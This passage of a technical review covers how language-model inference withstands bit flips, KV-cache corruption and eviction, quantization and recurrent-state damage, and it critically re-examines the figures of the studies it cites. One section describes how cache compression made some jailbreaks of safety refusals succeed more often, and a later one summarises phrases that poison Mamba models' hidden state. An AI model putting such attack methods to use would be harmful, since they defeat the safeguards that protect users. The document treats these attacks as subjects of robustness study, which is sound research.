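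Faults at a random decode step did much less harm, lowering HumanEval scores by 0.44 points when they hit activations and 0.58 when they hit weights. This is partly because LLMFI allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, so many faults came too late to affect a short program. When Huang and colleagues injected faults at fixed steps instead, Phi recovered less easily from faults in its first few decode steps than from later ones. They also injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64 on a single GSM8K problem. At most of these steps Phi still solved the problem nearly every time, but at two of them its accuracy fell by up to 10 per cent. They suspect that these two steps produce tokens on which the reasoning depends, such as a number in a calculation. A narrow margin at those steps could have the same effect.

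We would also expect a cache fault to do the most harm in long answers, because the damaged entry stays in place while the model writes. ARC cannot measure this, since its answers depend on one token. Huang and colleagues mention similar trends for cache faults on generative tasks, but give figures only for ARC. Their conclusion that the cache is more resilient than the weights is therefore much better supported for short answers than for long ones.

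A larger study had a similar result for weights. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, ran more than 13 million fault injections, mainly on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They assumed that error-correcting memory would repair a single flip in a weight, so they flipped two bits of the same weight and compared the effect with one or two flips in an activation. Weight faults did more harm, even when the activation also had two flips. Performance fell by 2.28 per cent on average, relative to the fault-free score. The largest fall was 13.09 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with faulty weights.

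Sun and colleagues traced individual errors to find out why. A wrong weight corrupts the same position in the vector of every token the model processes, and the next layer spreads the error to the rest of each vector. A wrong activation initially affects one token's vector, and the next normalisation step often limits its spread. Weight faults also made more outputs repetitive or meaningless, at 13.28 per cent on GSM8K compared with about 1 per cent for activation faults. These appear to be Qwen2.5-7B's figures, since activation faults had this effect on fewer than 0.1 per cent of Falcon3-7B's outputs. Most of the other wrong answers were still coherent.

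*Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that weights and activations differ in sensitivity. Its main figures, for the older models BERT and GPT-2, measure how much a protective method helps, so they do not show which of the two is more sensitive.

### Which parts of the network are most sensitive?

Huang and colleagues also varied the layer in which an activation fault occurred at the first token. On ARC, Phi scored between 81.26 and 82.21 per cent when the fault was in any of the first 29 layers, and between 80.16 and 80.39 per cent when it was in the last three. DeepSeek and Gemma also scored lower when the fault was in the late layers. They conclude that the layers after a fault can partly correct it, and that a fault near the end leaves too few layers to do so.

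Within the last layer, faults did the most harm in the step where the perceptron compresses its expanded vector back to normal size. They reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 76.78 per cent in Phi, 72.13 in DeepSeek and 74.58 in Gemma, 7 to 10 points below normal. Faults in the expansion step did the least harm. Huang and colleagues argue that expansion spreads an error over more numbers, while compression concentrates it.

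The position of the two steps could explain the result just as well. LLMFI flips the bit after the multiplication, so an error in the compressed vector goes directly into the residual stream, while an error in the expanded vector first passes through a nonlinear function and another multiplication. The output projection of attention would be a useful test, because its output is also added directly to the residual stream but the projection does not shorten the vector. If it were as sensitive as the compression step, position would be the better explanation.

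The results also differ in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single perceptron in a layer with several "experts" and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with the larger Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion parameters. A weight fault in prefill lowered the MoE model's score by 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, while the smaller model's fell by 1.38 and 2.33. Only 20 to 30 per cent of the experts were active in these tests, so many flips hit weights that the model did not use. Activation faults in prefill hurt the MoE model more than the smaller one, lowering its score by 1.30 points against 1.12 on ARC and 2.06 against 1.29 on BoolQ.

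Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where a mixture-of-experts version of Llama 3.2 was slightly more fragile than the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, although it was more robust on translation and question answering. They suggest that a faulty expert alters the vectors that reach later routers, which then choose different experts. Faults in the router itself changed the choice of experts in 78.6 per cent of their tests, and in 47.4 per cent of those cases at least one output token changed too. The two studies used different models and numbers of flips, and two pairs of models are too few to tell which result is typical. Neither comparison included cache faults.

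### Do the cache figures add up?

Huang and colleagues also report Phi's cache results separately for keys and values, and these don't quite fit the overall result. Flips in cached keys reduced accuracy on ARC from 85.20 per cent to 84.16, a loss of 1.04 points, and flips in cached values reduced it to 84.28, a loss of 0.92. Phi's cache holds as many numbers in keys as in values, so random flips across both should reduce accuracy by about 0.98 points, but the reported loss is 0.78.

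The gap is about two questions out of 1,162, so it may be noise. The results for keys and values are also only one or two questions apart, too close to show which is more sensitive. We might have expected a larger difference, because a flipped bit in a value can change a head's output much more than one in a key. Perhaps the extreme errors in either place are bad enough to spoil an answer that depends on one token.

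Faults in some individual layers did more damage. Accuracy was 82.50 per cent with faults in layer 8 of Phi's cache and 73.33 per cent with faults in layer 9. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers matter more for combining information from across the prompt. These accuracies are consistent with an average loss of 0.78 points only if layer 9 accounts for nearly half of the total loss and the 30 layers other than 8 and 9 lose an average of about 0.35 points each.

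That is possible, but the tests may have been small. The smallest test that gives exactly these two percentages has 120 answers, with 99 and 88 correct. If each layer's test was that small, a difference of 11 answers between two of the 32 layers could easily be chance. Deciding whether layer 9 needs special protection would take a larger test.

### One bit does most of the damage

Most bit flips do almost no harm, although an average over random bits suggests that each does a little. Huang and colleagues injected activation faults into Phi during prefill and measured BoolQ accuracy separately for each bit position. Flips in bit 14, the top exponent bit, reduced accuracy from 84.00 per cent without faults to 62.79 per cent. Flips in other positions gave accuracies between 80.46 and 92.89 per cent.

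Flipping bit 14 lowers accuracy by 21.2 points, and one random flip in sixteen lands on it, which alone would give an average loss of 1.33 points. The measured average for activation faults in prefill was 1.29, so the other 15 bits seem to contribute nothing. A typical random flip is therefore harmless, but a flip of bit 14 causes about 16 times the average loss. The accuracy of 92.89 per cent is odd, though, because random damage should not raise accuracy by almost nine points. The test of individual bits may have used a different set of questions from the main experiment, which would make this calculation approximate.

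The experiment with two flips in the same weight supports the same conclusion. Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 65.5 per cent without faults, 63.97 with one flip in prefill and 61.92 with two. Huang and colleagues describe the resilience to two flips as slightly lower, but the accuracy loss more than doubles, from about 1.6 points to 3.6. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include bit 14, which alone would raise the loss to about 3.1 points.

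Sun and colleagues found that bit 14 also caused more wrong answers than any other bit. Nearly all the repetitive or meaningless outputs came from the two highest flipped bits, and none came from flips confined to the mantissa.

The number format therefore matters greatly. Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers as the most robust, followed by float16, float32 and BF16. BF16 comes last because a flip in its top exponent bit causes a far larger error than the same flip in float16. Float32 has the same exponent range as BF16 but twice as many bits, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit. A flip in an integer cannot produce a number outside a fixed range. Sun and colleagues confirmed the advantage of integers for weights. With two flips per weight, versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights kept nearly 100 per cent of their performance, substantially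 more than the BF16 version.

Servers often store weights and cache in different formats, which could reverse the order found in float16. A model with 4-bit weights and a BF16 cache might well be more sensitive to a bit flip in the cache than to one in the weights, because only the cached value could become extremely large.

### When the fault is in the processor

In LLMFI, every fault reaches a number inside the model, but many hardware faults stop the program first. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the inputs of each instruction. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. With one flip per run, the program crashed or at least one output token changed in 21.7 per cent of runs. With eight flips, this happened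 in 85.6 per cent.

This steep rise is consistent with the faults acting separately rather than reinforcing each other. If each of eight faults independently had a 21.7 per cent chance of making a run abnormal, 85.9 per cent of runs would be abnormal, which is almost exactly what Chai and colleagues measured.

Many of the abnormal runs were crashes. Flips in the lower bits of a register crashed 17 per cent of runs on average and silently changed the output in fewer than 1 per cent. A flip can easily corrupt a memory address, and the GPU stops the program when it tries to use that address. Silent changes became common only at bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, where they occurred in 23.4 per cent of runs in GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent in Llama 3.2. Chai and colleagues traced 89 per cent of 200 silent changes to wrong numbers and the rest to data read from or written to the wrong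 place. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

The output matrix was the most sensitive component. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18 per cent of the errors there changed the output, compared with roughly 3 to 6 per cent for attention and perceptrons across the models and usually less than 2 per cent for normalisation. Some early layers were also fragile. The figure approached 30 per cent in the first layer of Llama3.2-3B. Huang and colleagues instead found the last layers most fragile, possibly because their test covered only the first token of the answer. A fault in an early layer at any other time can also damage the cache in all the layers above it. Chai and colleagues also counted any changed token, even if the answer was still correct.

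The studies also disagree about GSM8K, a set of maths problems, which was among the more robust tasks for Chai and colleagues but the most fragile for Sun and colleagues. However, Chai and colleagues used only one GSM8K problem, which each model could reliably solve, because GPU experiments at this level are so slow. There is no clear trend with model size either. Sun and colleagues found none in Qwen2.5 models between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Chai and colleagues found fewer abnormal runs in the larger model of each family, but mixed results on individual tasks.

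These register faults reveal little about the difference between weights and cache. If a bit flips in a weight or cached value after the processor has loaded it, the copy in memory is still correct and the next step uses the right number. Either way, the fault behaves more like an activation error.

### Many errors at once

Some studies give every stored bit a small chance of flipping, so a run can contain anything from no errors to millions. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this method to weights, at error rates from 10^−12 to 10^−4 per bit. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths, and programming models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems.

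At low error rates, most of the corrupted maths answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, some answers mixed languages or stopped early, and at the highest rates the models produced only meaningless tokens. Huang and colleagues also saw their DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after some faults. The change was more sudden on programming problems, where faulty reasoning dominated up to a rate of 10^−9 and all corrupted outputs beyond that were meaningless tokens.

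A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10^11 bits. A bit-flip rate of 10^−9 therefore flips about 110 of them, including about seven top exponent bits, so a sudden collapse is not surprising. At 10^−12, about nine runs in ten contain no flip at all, so most of the faulty reasoning at that rate probably comes from mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Wen and colleagues found attention and perceptron weights most sensitive and the embedding table most robust. They used the same error rate everywhere, so larger components received more flips. In the three DeepSeek models, the perceptrons typically hold over 60 per cent of the weights. A flip in the embedding table also has no effect unless the text contains the token whose row is damaged. The ranking therefore helps decide which component to protect, but it doesn't show which is most sensitive to a single flip.

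Xia and Zhang ran a similar test on a cache kept in embedded DRAM, a compact memory that loses its charge unless the hardware refreshes it regularly. Refreshing less often saves energy but causes errors, so they wanted to know how many errors a model could tolerate. They simulated random bit flips in the cache of LLaMA2-7B and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It was 5.47 without errors, rose by less than 0.1 at error rates below 10^−3, and rose sharply at higher rates.

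The cache tolerated an error rate a million times higher than the one at which Wen and colleagues saw weights fail, but the models and tests were different, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Perplexity also leaves out an important kind of damage. The model predicts each token of a given text, so its wrong predictions are never added to the text, where they could mislead later ones.

The number format could matter even more. At 4 GB for 8,192 tokens, LLaMA2-7B's cache holds 262,144 numbers per token. An error rate of 10^−3 would flip about 4,200 bits per token, about 260 of them in bit 14. If the cache was in float16, it is hard to see how perplexity could stay almost unchanged, since single flips of bit 14 did so much harm in Phi. Errors in integers would be far milder, and the arithmetic units in this design do work on 8-bit numbers. If the simulation used an integer format for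 the cache, the result would not apply to the float16 and BF16 caches in the other studies.

The comparisons within the experiment are easier to interpret. Bit flips did more harm in the upper eight bits than in the lower eight, and more in tokens that received much attention than in tokens that received little. Xia and Zhang therefore refresh the upper bits of important tokens every 0.36 milliseconds and the lower bits of unimportant ones every 7.2 milliseconds, which gives an average error rate of 2 × 10^−3. With this scheme, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity was 5.74, and its accuracy on the harder ARC questions fell from 46.33 to 45.93 per cent. These results also include the effect of evicting cache entries, so they do not isolate the effect of the bit errors. H2O, an eviction method they ran for comparison, reached a perplexity of 5.70, so much of the increase in perplexity may come from eviction.

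## What happens when cached entries are deleted, replaced or filled with noise?

Unlike a bit flip, which changes one number, software errors, memory-saving methods and tampering can change the keys and values of many tokens at once. The result depends largely on what replaces them. In one small test, random noise in 2 per cent of the cache ruined nearly every answer, while zeros or entries from an unrelated text did far less damage to the same models. Careful deletion can do even less harm. The best methods discard more than half of the cache with almost no effect on the answers, as long as they keep the entries needed to answer the next question.

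### Random noise in cached keys

Hossain and colleagues, whose theoretical bound we examined earlier, also ran experiments in which they damaged cached keys but left the values unchanged. They added random noise to the keys, set some of them to zero, or rotated them, which changes a key's direction but not its length. They mainly tested GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma-7B, and typically damaged keys in one layer.

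Noise had the largest effects. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 77.4 to 7.2. On SST-2, where a model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.0 to 69.5 per cent, a relative loss of 23.6 per cent. Hossain and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring exact positions in a text are much more sensitive than simple classification. These figures overstate the difference, though, because guessing scores close to zero on SQuAD but about 50 per cent on SST-2, where the noise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

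Both results come from very strong noise, with a standard deviation of 5.0, although the paper's description of the experiments lists values only up to 0.2. The paper also doesn't identify the model that produced them. The noise was in layer 3. Damage to that layer had no effect on GPT-2 Medium's accuracy in a separate test, but on SST-2 it strongly affected DistilBERT, a small model that Hossain and colleagues used for additional tests. The two results may well come from DistilBERT. That model reads a whole text at once and generates nothing, so it has no cache to carry from one step to the next, and damaging its keys is closer to an activation error than to cache corruption.

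The results for the named models are weaker and harder to interpret. Rotating keys in GPT-2 Medium lowered its next-token accuracy by 16.7 per cent and more than doubled its perplexity. Setting keys to zero in LLaMA-2 7B left accuracy unchanged and lowered perplexity by 43 per cent. Hossain and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to overconfidence, which could explain it only if they measured perplexity on the model's own output. On other text, overconfidence raises perplexity because the model gives many of the actual next words a very low probability.

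Several other tests could not have detected damage. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-2 7B scored exactly 60.0 per cent in every condition, as they would if they always gave the same answer. Gemma-7B scored 0 per cent even with an intact cache, because its tokens did not match the expected labels. Phi-3 Mini, used as an agent that plans and takes actions, completed no tasks in one of two frameworks, with or without noise.

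One result suggests that damage to cached documents matters more than damage at other stages. When a model answered questions from retrieved documents, damage to the cached documents lowered the average support for its answers from 0.325 to 0.287, on a scale from 0 to 1. Damage before retrieval or during generation lowered it only to about 0.32. Overall, the experiments show that strong noise in one layer can ruin a task, but they don't show how much noise a current generative model can tolerate.

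### Noise, zeros and entries from another text

*KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, a small 2026 test by an author writing as canarypwn, compares the effects of replacing cached entries with random noise, zeros, or keys and values from an unrelated prompt. The author replaced a random share of the cache while Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B worked on 100 maths problems from GSM8K. The idea came from a bug in SGLang, a program for serving language models, that scrambled a model's cache but reduced its accuracy surprisingly little.

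The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Share of cache replaced | 7B, noise | 7B, zeros | 7B, other text | 1.5B, noise | 1.5B, zeros | 1.5B, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 87 | 87 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 2% | 2 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 39 | 55 |
| 10% | 2 | 62 | 81 | 0 | 15 | 41 |
| 20% | 3 | 36 | 63 | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| 30% | 2 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

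With 100 problems, a score of 87 has a margin of error of about 7 points. A difference of one or two problems could therefore easily be random variation, but the gap between noise and the other replacements is far too large to be chance.

This personal report has not been peer-reviewed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote most of the program, and canarypwn checked only briefly that it modified the cache correctly. The code and results are public, but the report omits the strength of the noise and a precise definition of a cache entry. It is also unclear whether the damage accumulates. If a fresh 2 per cent of the cache were overwritten at every step, 87 per cent of the prompt's entries would be wrong after 100 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B solved 75 problems, which would be unlikely with that much of its cache set to zero, so the damage probably does not accumulate.

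The larger model clearly coped better than the smaller one with zeros and unrelated text. With random noise, both models had already collapsed to near zero at 2 per cent, the lowest rate in the comparison. The report concludes from this that larger models are no more resistant to random noise, but the larger model might still do better at lower rates.

In a second test, canarypwn added noise to seven of the 7B model's 28 layers at a time. With 2 per cent of the entries in those layers replaced, the model solved 64 problems when the noise was in the first seven layers, 51 when it was in the second seven, 86 in the third and 12 in the last. Canarypwn's report describes the last layers as the place where reasoning happens, but there are simpler explanations. Layers differ in the typical size of their keys and values, so the same noise may be extreme in one layer and mild in another. There are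 also fewer layers left to correct errors that occur near the end, which is how Huang and colleagues explained the sensitivity of late layers to bit flips.

### Why noise is worse than zeros

Suppose a head attends to 100 cached tokens. The relevant one has a score of 5, and the other 99 have a score of 0. The softmax gives the relevant token 60 per cent of the attention. The next table shows what happens when the key of one irrelevant token changes.

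| Change to one irrelevant key | Attention to that token | Attention to the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the key becomes zero | 0.4% | 60.0% |
| Score rises by 0.2 | 0.5% | 59.9% |
| Score rises by 5 | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Score rises by 10 | 98.9% | 0.7% |

A zero key always has a score of 0, so it takes little attention away from a token with a high score. A random key can have any score, and because the softmax is exponential, one high score is enough to take almost all the attention. The head then passes on that token's value, which is also random.

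This also explains why the strength of the noise in Hossain and colleagues' experiments matters so much. If the numbers in a query are around 1 in size, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically shifts a score by about 0.2, which has little effect on attention. With a standard deviation of 5, the largest shift among 99 irrelevant tokens would typically be around 12, and one or two of those tokens would receive nearly all the attention.

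Entries from another text have normal sizes, and most of their keys probably match the current query poorly. Attention can therefore give them little weight, as it does with irrelevant sentences in a prompt, so the main loss is the information they replaced. Replacing entries with zeros removes the same information but did more damage in both models, possibly because a zero key raises any negative attention score to zero, which gives the token more weight, and its zero value then dilutes the output.

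Zero can be an unusual value in other parts of a model too. *The Key Handoff* (2026) replaced the outputs of some layers at the last token in Nemotron-H, a model that combines attention with another kind of memory. Replacing the outputs of one group of layers with their average values reduced accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 67.3, while replacing them with zeros reduced it to 50.7. In an earlier group, accuracy fell to 62.2 per cent with averages and 32.3 with zeros. These outputs were activations, not cached entries, but the results fit the same explanation, that a replacement does less harm when it resembles what the later layers normally receive.

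### Replacing the recent past with another conversation

Plausible entries can still cause a different kind of harm. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. While a model was explaining how to make espresso, they overwrote part of its cache with the cache from an explanation of the life of a star. The replacement was a continuous block covering between a quarter and three quarters of the most recent tokens, unlike the scattered entries in canarypwn's test.

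Replacing cached entries changed the topic of the answer in 64 of 324 set-ups, and in all 64 the replacement covered every layer. Overwriting only a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The total of 324 is consistent with 108 set-ups covering every layer, in which case about 59 per cent of those changed topic.

Some answers switched from coffee to stars at once and stayed there. Others alternated between the two topics, and some changed only after a long delay. Replacing more of the cache did not always produce a cleaner change. With 25 per cent replaced, one run of Qwen3-8B wrote about coffee for roughly another 800 tokens before turning to stars. Replacing 50 per cent made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and replacing 75 per cent caused an immediate and fluent change of topic. Ganesh and colleagues tested one pair of topics with default decoding settings,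 so chance may account for part of this pattern.

Even after long passages about stars, the models tended to end with a table summarising espresso, as they did without any tampering. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the plan for this table forms early in the answer. However, the oldest part of the cache, including the original question, was still intact, so the models could also have produced the table by drawing on the question, without any early plan.

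Damage to only some layers had subtler effects. When the cached history in the later layers of Qwen3-14B was replaced with the wrong one, a numbered list reached item 8 and then restarted at item 6. The same replacement in the early layers left the list in order. A reader might mistake the repeated numbers for an ordinary slip, so this kind of change is harder to notice than a collapse.

### How much of the cache can go?

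Eviction is deliberate, so it can remove the cached entries that seem least useful. How many it can remove depends on the method and on when the entries have to be selected.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight cache compression methods on 2,600 prompts with Qwen3-8B in *KVDiagnosis*. Six of the methods discard cached entries, one removes parts of each key and one stores numbers less precisely. They compared each answer with the one from the full cache to measure the harm rate, which is the share of correct answers that became wrong under compression.

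Averaged across all methods, the lightest setting, which usually keeps 75 per cent of the entries, turned between 7 and 10 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the set of tasks. The most aggressive setting, which usually keeps 25 per cent, did so for between 36 and 46 per cent. Results varied widely between methods. The score with the full cache was 90.0. With a quarter of the entries, AdaKV scored 80.0 and TOVA 79.1, but StreamingLLM scored only 33.3, because it keeps just the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

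Methods with nearly identical average scores can do different damage. At the lightest setting, four methods stayed within 0.3 points of the full cache, but their harm rates ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. Two of them, SnapKV and TOVA, also made mistakes on largely different questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the questions that both got wrong made up less than 39 per cent of those that at least one got wrong.

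Qiu and colleagues repeated part of the test on other models. On questions about documents, moving from the lightest to the most aggressive setting raised the harm rate from 8.9 to 38.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B, from 7.7 to 29.5 per cent in Falcon3-7B and from 2.1 to 15.9 per cent in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The largest model lost the fewest answers, but three models from different families are too few to show that size is the reason.

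If the question is available when the cache is compressed, an eviction method can keep the passages that answer it. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) reports that keeping only 25 to 50 per cent of the cache does little harm in this case. Most of the damage occurs when a server compresses a long conversation or an agent's history before the user asks the next question. If turn 21 mentions a password and nobody asks about it until ten turns later, the method may have had no reason to keep it. The server may also be unable to tell that eviction caused the wrong answer. Standard eviction methods can compute warning signals from the entries they kept, but in the paper's tests these signals identified such failures no better than chance. The probability that the model assigned to its own output predicted wrong answers better than any signal from the cache,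 but it could not show whether eviction had caused them.

### Which tasks fail first

In *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025), Feng, Guo and colleagues, who had earlier developed CriticalKV, tested eviction under the harder condition, in which the method compresses a text before receiving the question. They give scores for 16 long-text tasks. The table shows seven of them for Llama-3.1-8B with 20 per cent of the cache kept. Layer-DefensiveKV is their new method.

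| Task | Full cache | StreamingLLM | CriticalKV | Layer-DefensiveKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document (MultiFieldQA) | 55.8 | 23.9 | 35.0 | 52.9 |
| Questions on a research paper (Qasper) | 44.7 | 19.8 | 32.6 | 42.9 |
| Questions on several documents (HotpotQA) | 57.6 | 39.4 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| Summaries of government reports | 34.4 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Trivia questions with examples | 92.4 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
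| Finding the passage that matches a summary | 99.5 | 29.5 | 93.0 | 100.0 |
| Code completion (LCC) | 63.4 | 65.6 | 67.1 | 67.6 |

With CriticalKV, performance drops most on questions about a single document, followed by summarization. Both tasks depend on details anywhere in the text, and the method cannot identify in advance which ones will be needed. Code completion improves slightly. The next line of a program often depends mainly on the lines just before it, which every method keeps. That would explain why StreamingLLM does well on code but so poorly at finding a passage. Performance on trivia questions also holds up well, perhaps because the model learned many of the answers in training.

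Most methods average the attention each entry receives from recent tokens and keep the entries with the highest scores, assuming that the same entries will stay important. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption on a summary by Llama-3.1-8B, discarding half of the cache. They measured importance with CriticalKV's product of attention weight and projected value size. When they chose entries by their importance to a single recent token, the remaining half held 92 per cent of the total importance on average, but only 34 per cent at the worst step. When they averaged over 32 recent tokens, the worst case was about the same, at 33 per cent.

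Their solution scores each entry by its highest importance to any of those 32 tokens, so an entry that mattered a lot once stays in the cache even if it mattered little the rest of the time. They also set a minimum score, because 32 tokens may not reveal every important entry. This raised the worst case to 61 per cent. In the full test with 40 per cent of the cache, CriticalKV lost 3.1 per cent of Llama's average score, and the new method lost nothing. With 20 per cent of the cache, CriticalKV lost 10.6 per cent and the new method lost 5.1 per cent. Layer-DefensiveKV, which also lets some layers keep more entries than others, further reduced the loss to 2.3 per cent.

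Missing evidence seems to cause most of the mistakes. Qiu and colleagues knew which sentences in each prompt contained the answer, so they could check how many of those sentences' tokens remained in each layer and head. In 63 per cent of the failures, a substantial part of the evidence was missing. In other failures, the evidence was still available but received less than half of its usual attention. In 96 such cases, they multiplied the evidence's attention weights by four before the softmax rescaled the total to 1. This corrected 28 answers, compared with 6 when they gave the same boost to unrelated tokens. Some failures are therefore reversible, because the information is still in the cache but receives too little attention.

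### What compression does to refusals

Compression can also change which requests a model refuses. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, studied its effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In tests on four model families, compression helped jailbreaks succeed in some cases and hindered them in others.

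Compressing the cache stopped some jailbreaks from working. The text these jailbreaks added to the prompt drew attention away from the harmful request, so the compression method discarded the request as unimportant. Compression also disrupted jailbreaks that had been optimised automatically against a model with a full cache. This protection is accidental and might not hold against an attacker who knew about the compression.

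Other jailbreaks became more effective with methods that merge several cached entries into one instead of discarding them. When such a method merged too much in the early layers, some attention heads stopped working normally, and jailbreaks written by people succeeded more often. Ma and colleagues report that their more cautious merging method reduced the success rate to zero. If a support assistant has to decline medical questions, a good score on maths or document questions after compression is therefore not enough evidence that it will still refuse.

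### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some newer models use much less KV cache because many of their layers replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates after each token. Mamba is a well-known example. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention, so they have both a recurrent state and a KV cache.

A damaged recurrent state behaves differently from a damaged cache entry. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASC*, give the update rule for one common design as

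S_t = S_(t−1) × Diag(α_t) × (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where S is the state, k and v are the new token's key and value, and β sets how strongly the model writes. Each α is between 0 and 1. The model first fades the old state by α, then removes what it had stored under a similar key, and finally adds the new value. Only the first term contains the old state, so an error in the state fades at least as fast as α dictates, as long as the tokens stay the same. An error in the KV cache does not fade at all.

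How fast an error fades varies greatly between models. From the weights of three models, Yu and colleagues estimated a median α of 0.471 for Kimi-Linear, 0.942 for Kimi-K3 and 0.969 for Qwen3-Next. At these rates, an error would halve in about 1, 12 and 22 tokens, respectively, but some parts of the state keep information for much longer.

Fading removes correct information along with the error. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) added errors to the states of recurrent models that had to keep track of a sequence of reorderings. In Mamba and its successor Mamba-3, the errors shrank gradually, mostly because the state as a whole was fading. Older types of recurrent network, whose updates respond to the state itself, corrected the errors, reducing them by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

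Larger models show partial recovery too. *LatentPort* (2026) transferred the recurrent state of a 4-billion-parameter model to a 9-billion-parameter one, using an approximate translation. In one test, processing the next 256 tokens of new text reduced the error relative to the correct state from 0.62 to 0.37.

Servers can also save copies of a recurrent state so that later requests with the same opening text can reuse them. An error in a running state fades as the text continues, but an error in a saved copy returns at full strength each time a request loads that copy, as with a damaged prefix block.

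A hybrid model has two memories, a KV cache and a recurrent state, and the effect of losing either one depends on the task. Yu and colleagues set one or the other to zero before asking a model to find a fact in a long text. Without the KV cache, the accuracy of Qwen3-Next-80B and Kimi-Linear-48B fell from 100 per cent to zero. Without the recurrent state, the models scored 99 and 100 per cent, respectively. The researchers warn that harder tasks, such as combining several facts, depend more on the recurrent state.

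In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found a task that depends more on the recurrent state than on the KV cache. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B an instruction such as "Answer only in French", then deleted one of the two memories before asking a question in another language. With only the recurrent state, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy in choosing the language. With only the KV cache, they used the right language about 1 per cent of the time, although they could still name it when asked.

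Deleting one of the two memories leaves the model with a combination that never occurs in normal use, and this could itself cause some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the intact KV cache from one text with the intact recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second. The tests used short, artificial prompts, but they show a risk for a support assistant on a hybrid model. If it lost its recurrent state, it might be able to repeat its instructions without following them.

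Ordinary input can also damage a recurrent state. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) showed in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that certain short phrases make a Mamba model overwrite much of what it has stored. They asked true-or-false questions about earlier text and scored the answers from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). With such a phrase in the prompt, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model's average score fell from 0.24 to 0.09. SmolLM3-3B, a model that uses only attention, stayed above 0.98. The comparison is uneven, because SmolLM3 was trained to follow instructions and this Mamba model was not. Pythia-2.8B, an attention model with the same size and training data as Mamba, scored only 0.03 without the phrase, so its score had little room to fall.

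Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid model with 52 billion parameters that uses Mamba in seven of every eight layers, still scored at least 0.99 after the same phrases. It failed only on phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues had optimised with access to a model's internal calculations. Attention probably helped against the simpler phrases, because the model could still retrieve the original text from the KV cache.

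## How much numerical precision can weights, activations and cache each lose?

Quantization keeps every number but makes nearly all of them slightly wrong, whereas eviction removes some cached tokens and leaves the others exact. Because engineers can quantize weights, activations and cache, and measure the lost precision in bits per number, they can compare all three on the same model and task. At 8 bits, reasoning models lose no measurable accuracy even with all three quantized. At 4 bits, quantizing the cache usually does the least harm, and quantizing activations seems to do the most. At 3 bits, every tested model loses accuracy. With a 2-bit cache, models perform close to normal only when engineers use elaborate methods.

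### Rounding with a shared scale

An integer of b bits can take 2^b values, which is 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits, 8 at 3 bits and only 4 at 2 bits. To fit real numbers into so few values, the software splits them into groups and stores two extra numbers for each group, its minimum m and a step size s:

s = (maximum − minimum) / (2^b − 1)

It then replaces each number x with the integer nearest to (x − m)/s. Multiplying that integer by s and adding m gives an approximation of x that is off by at most half a step.

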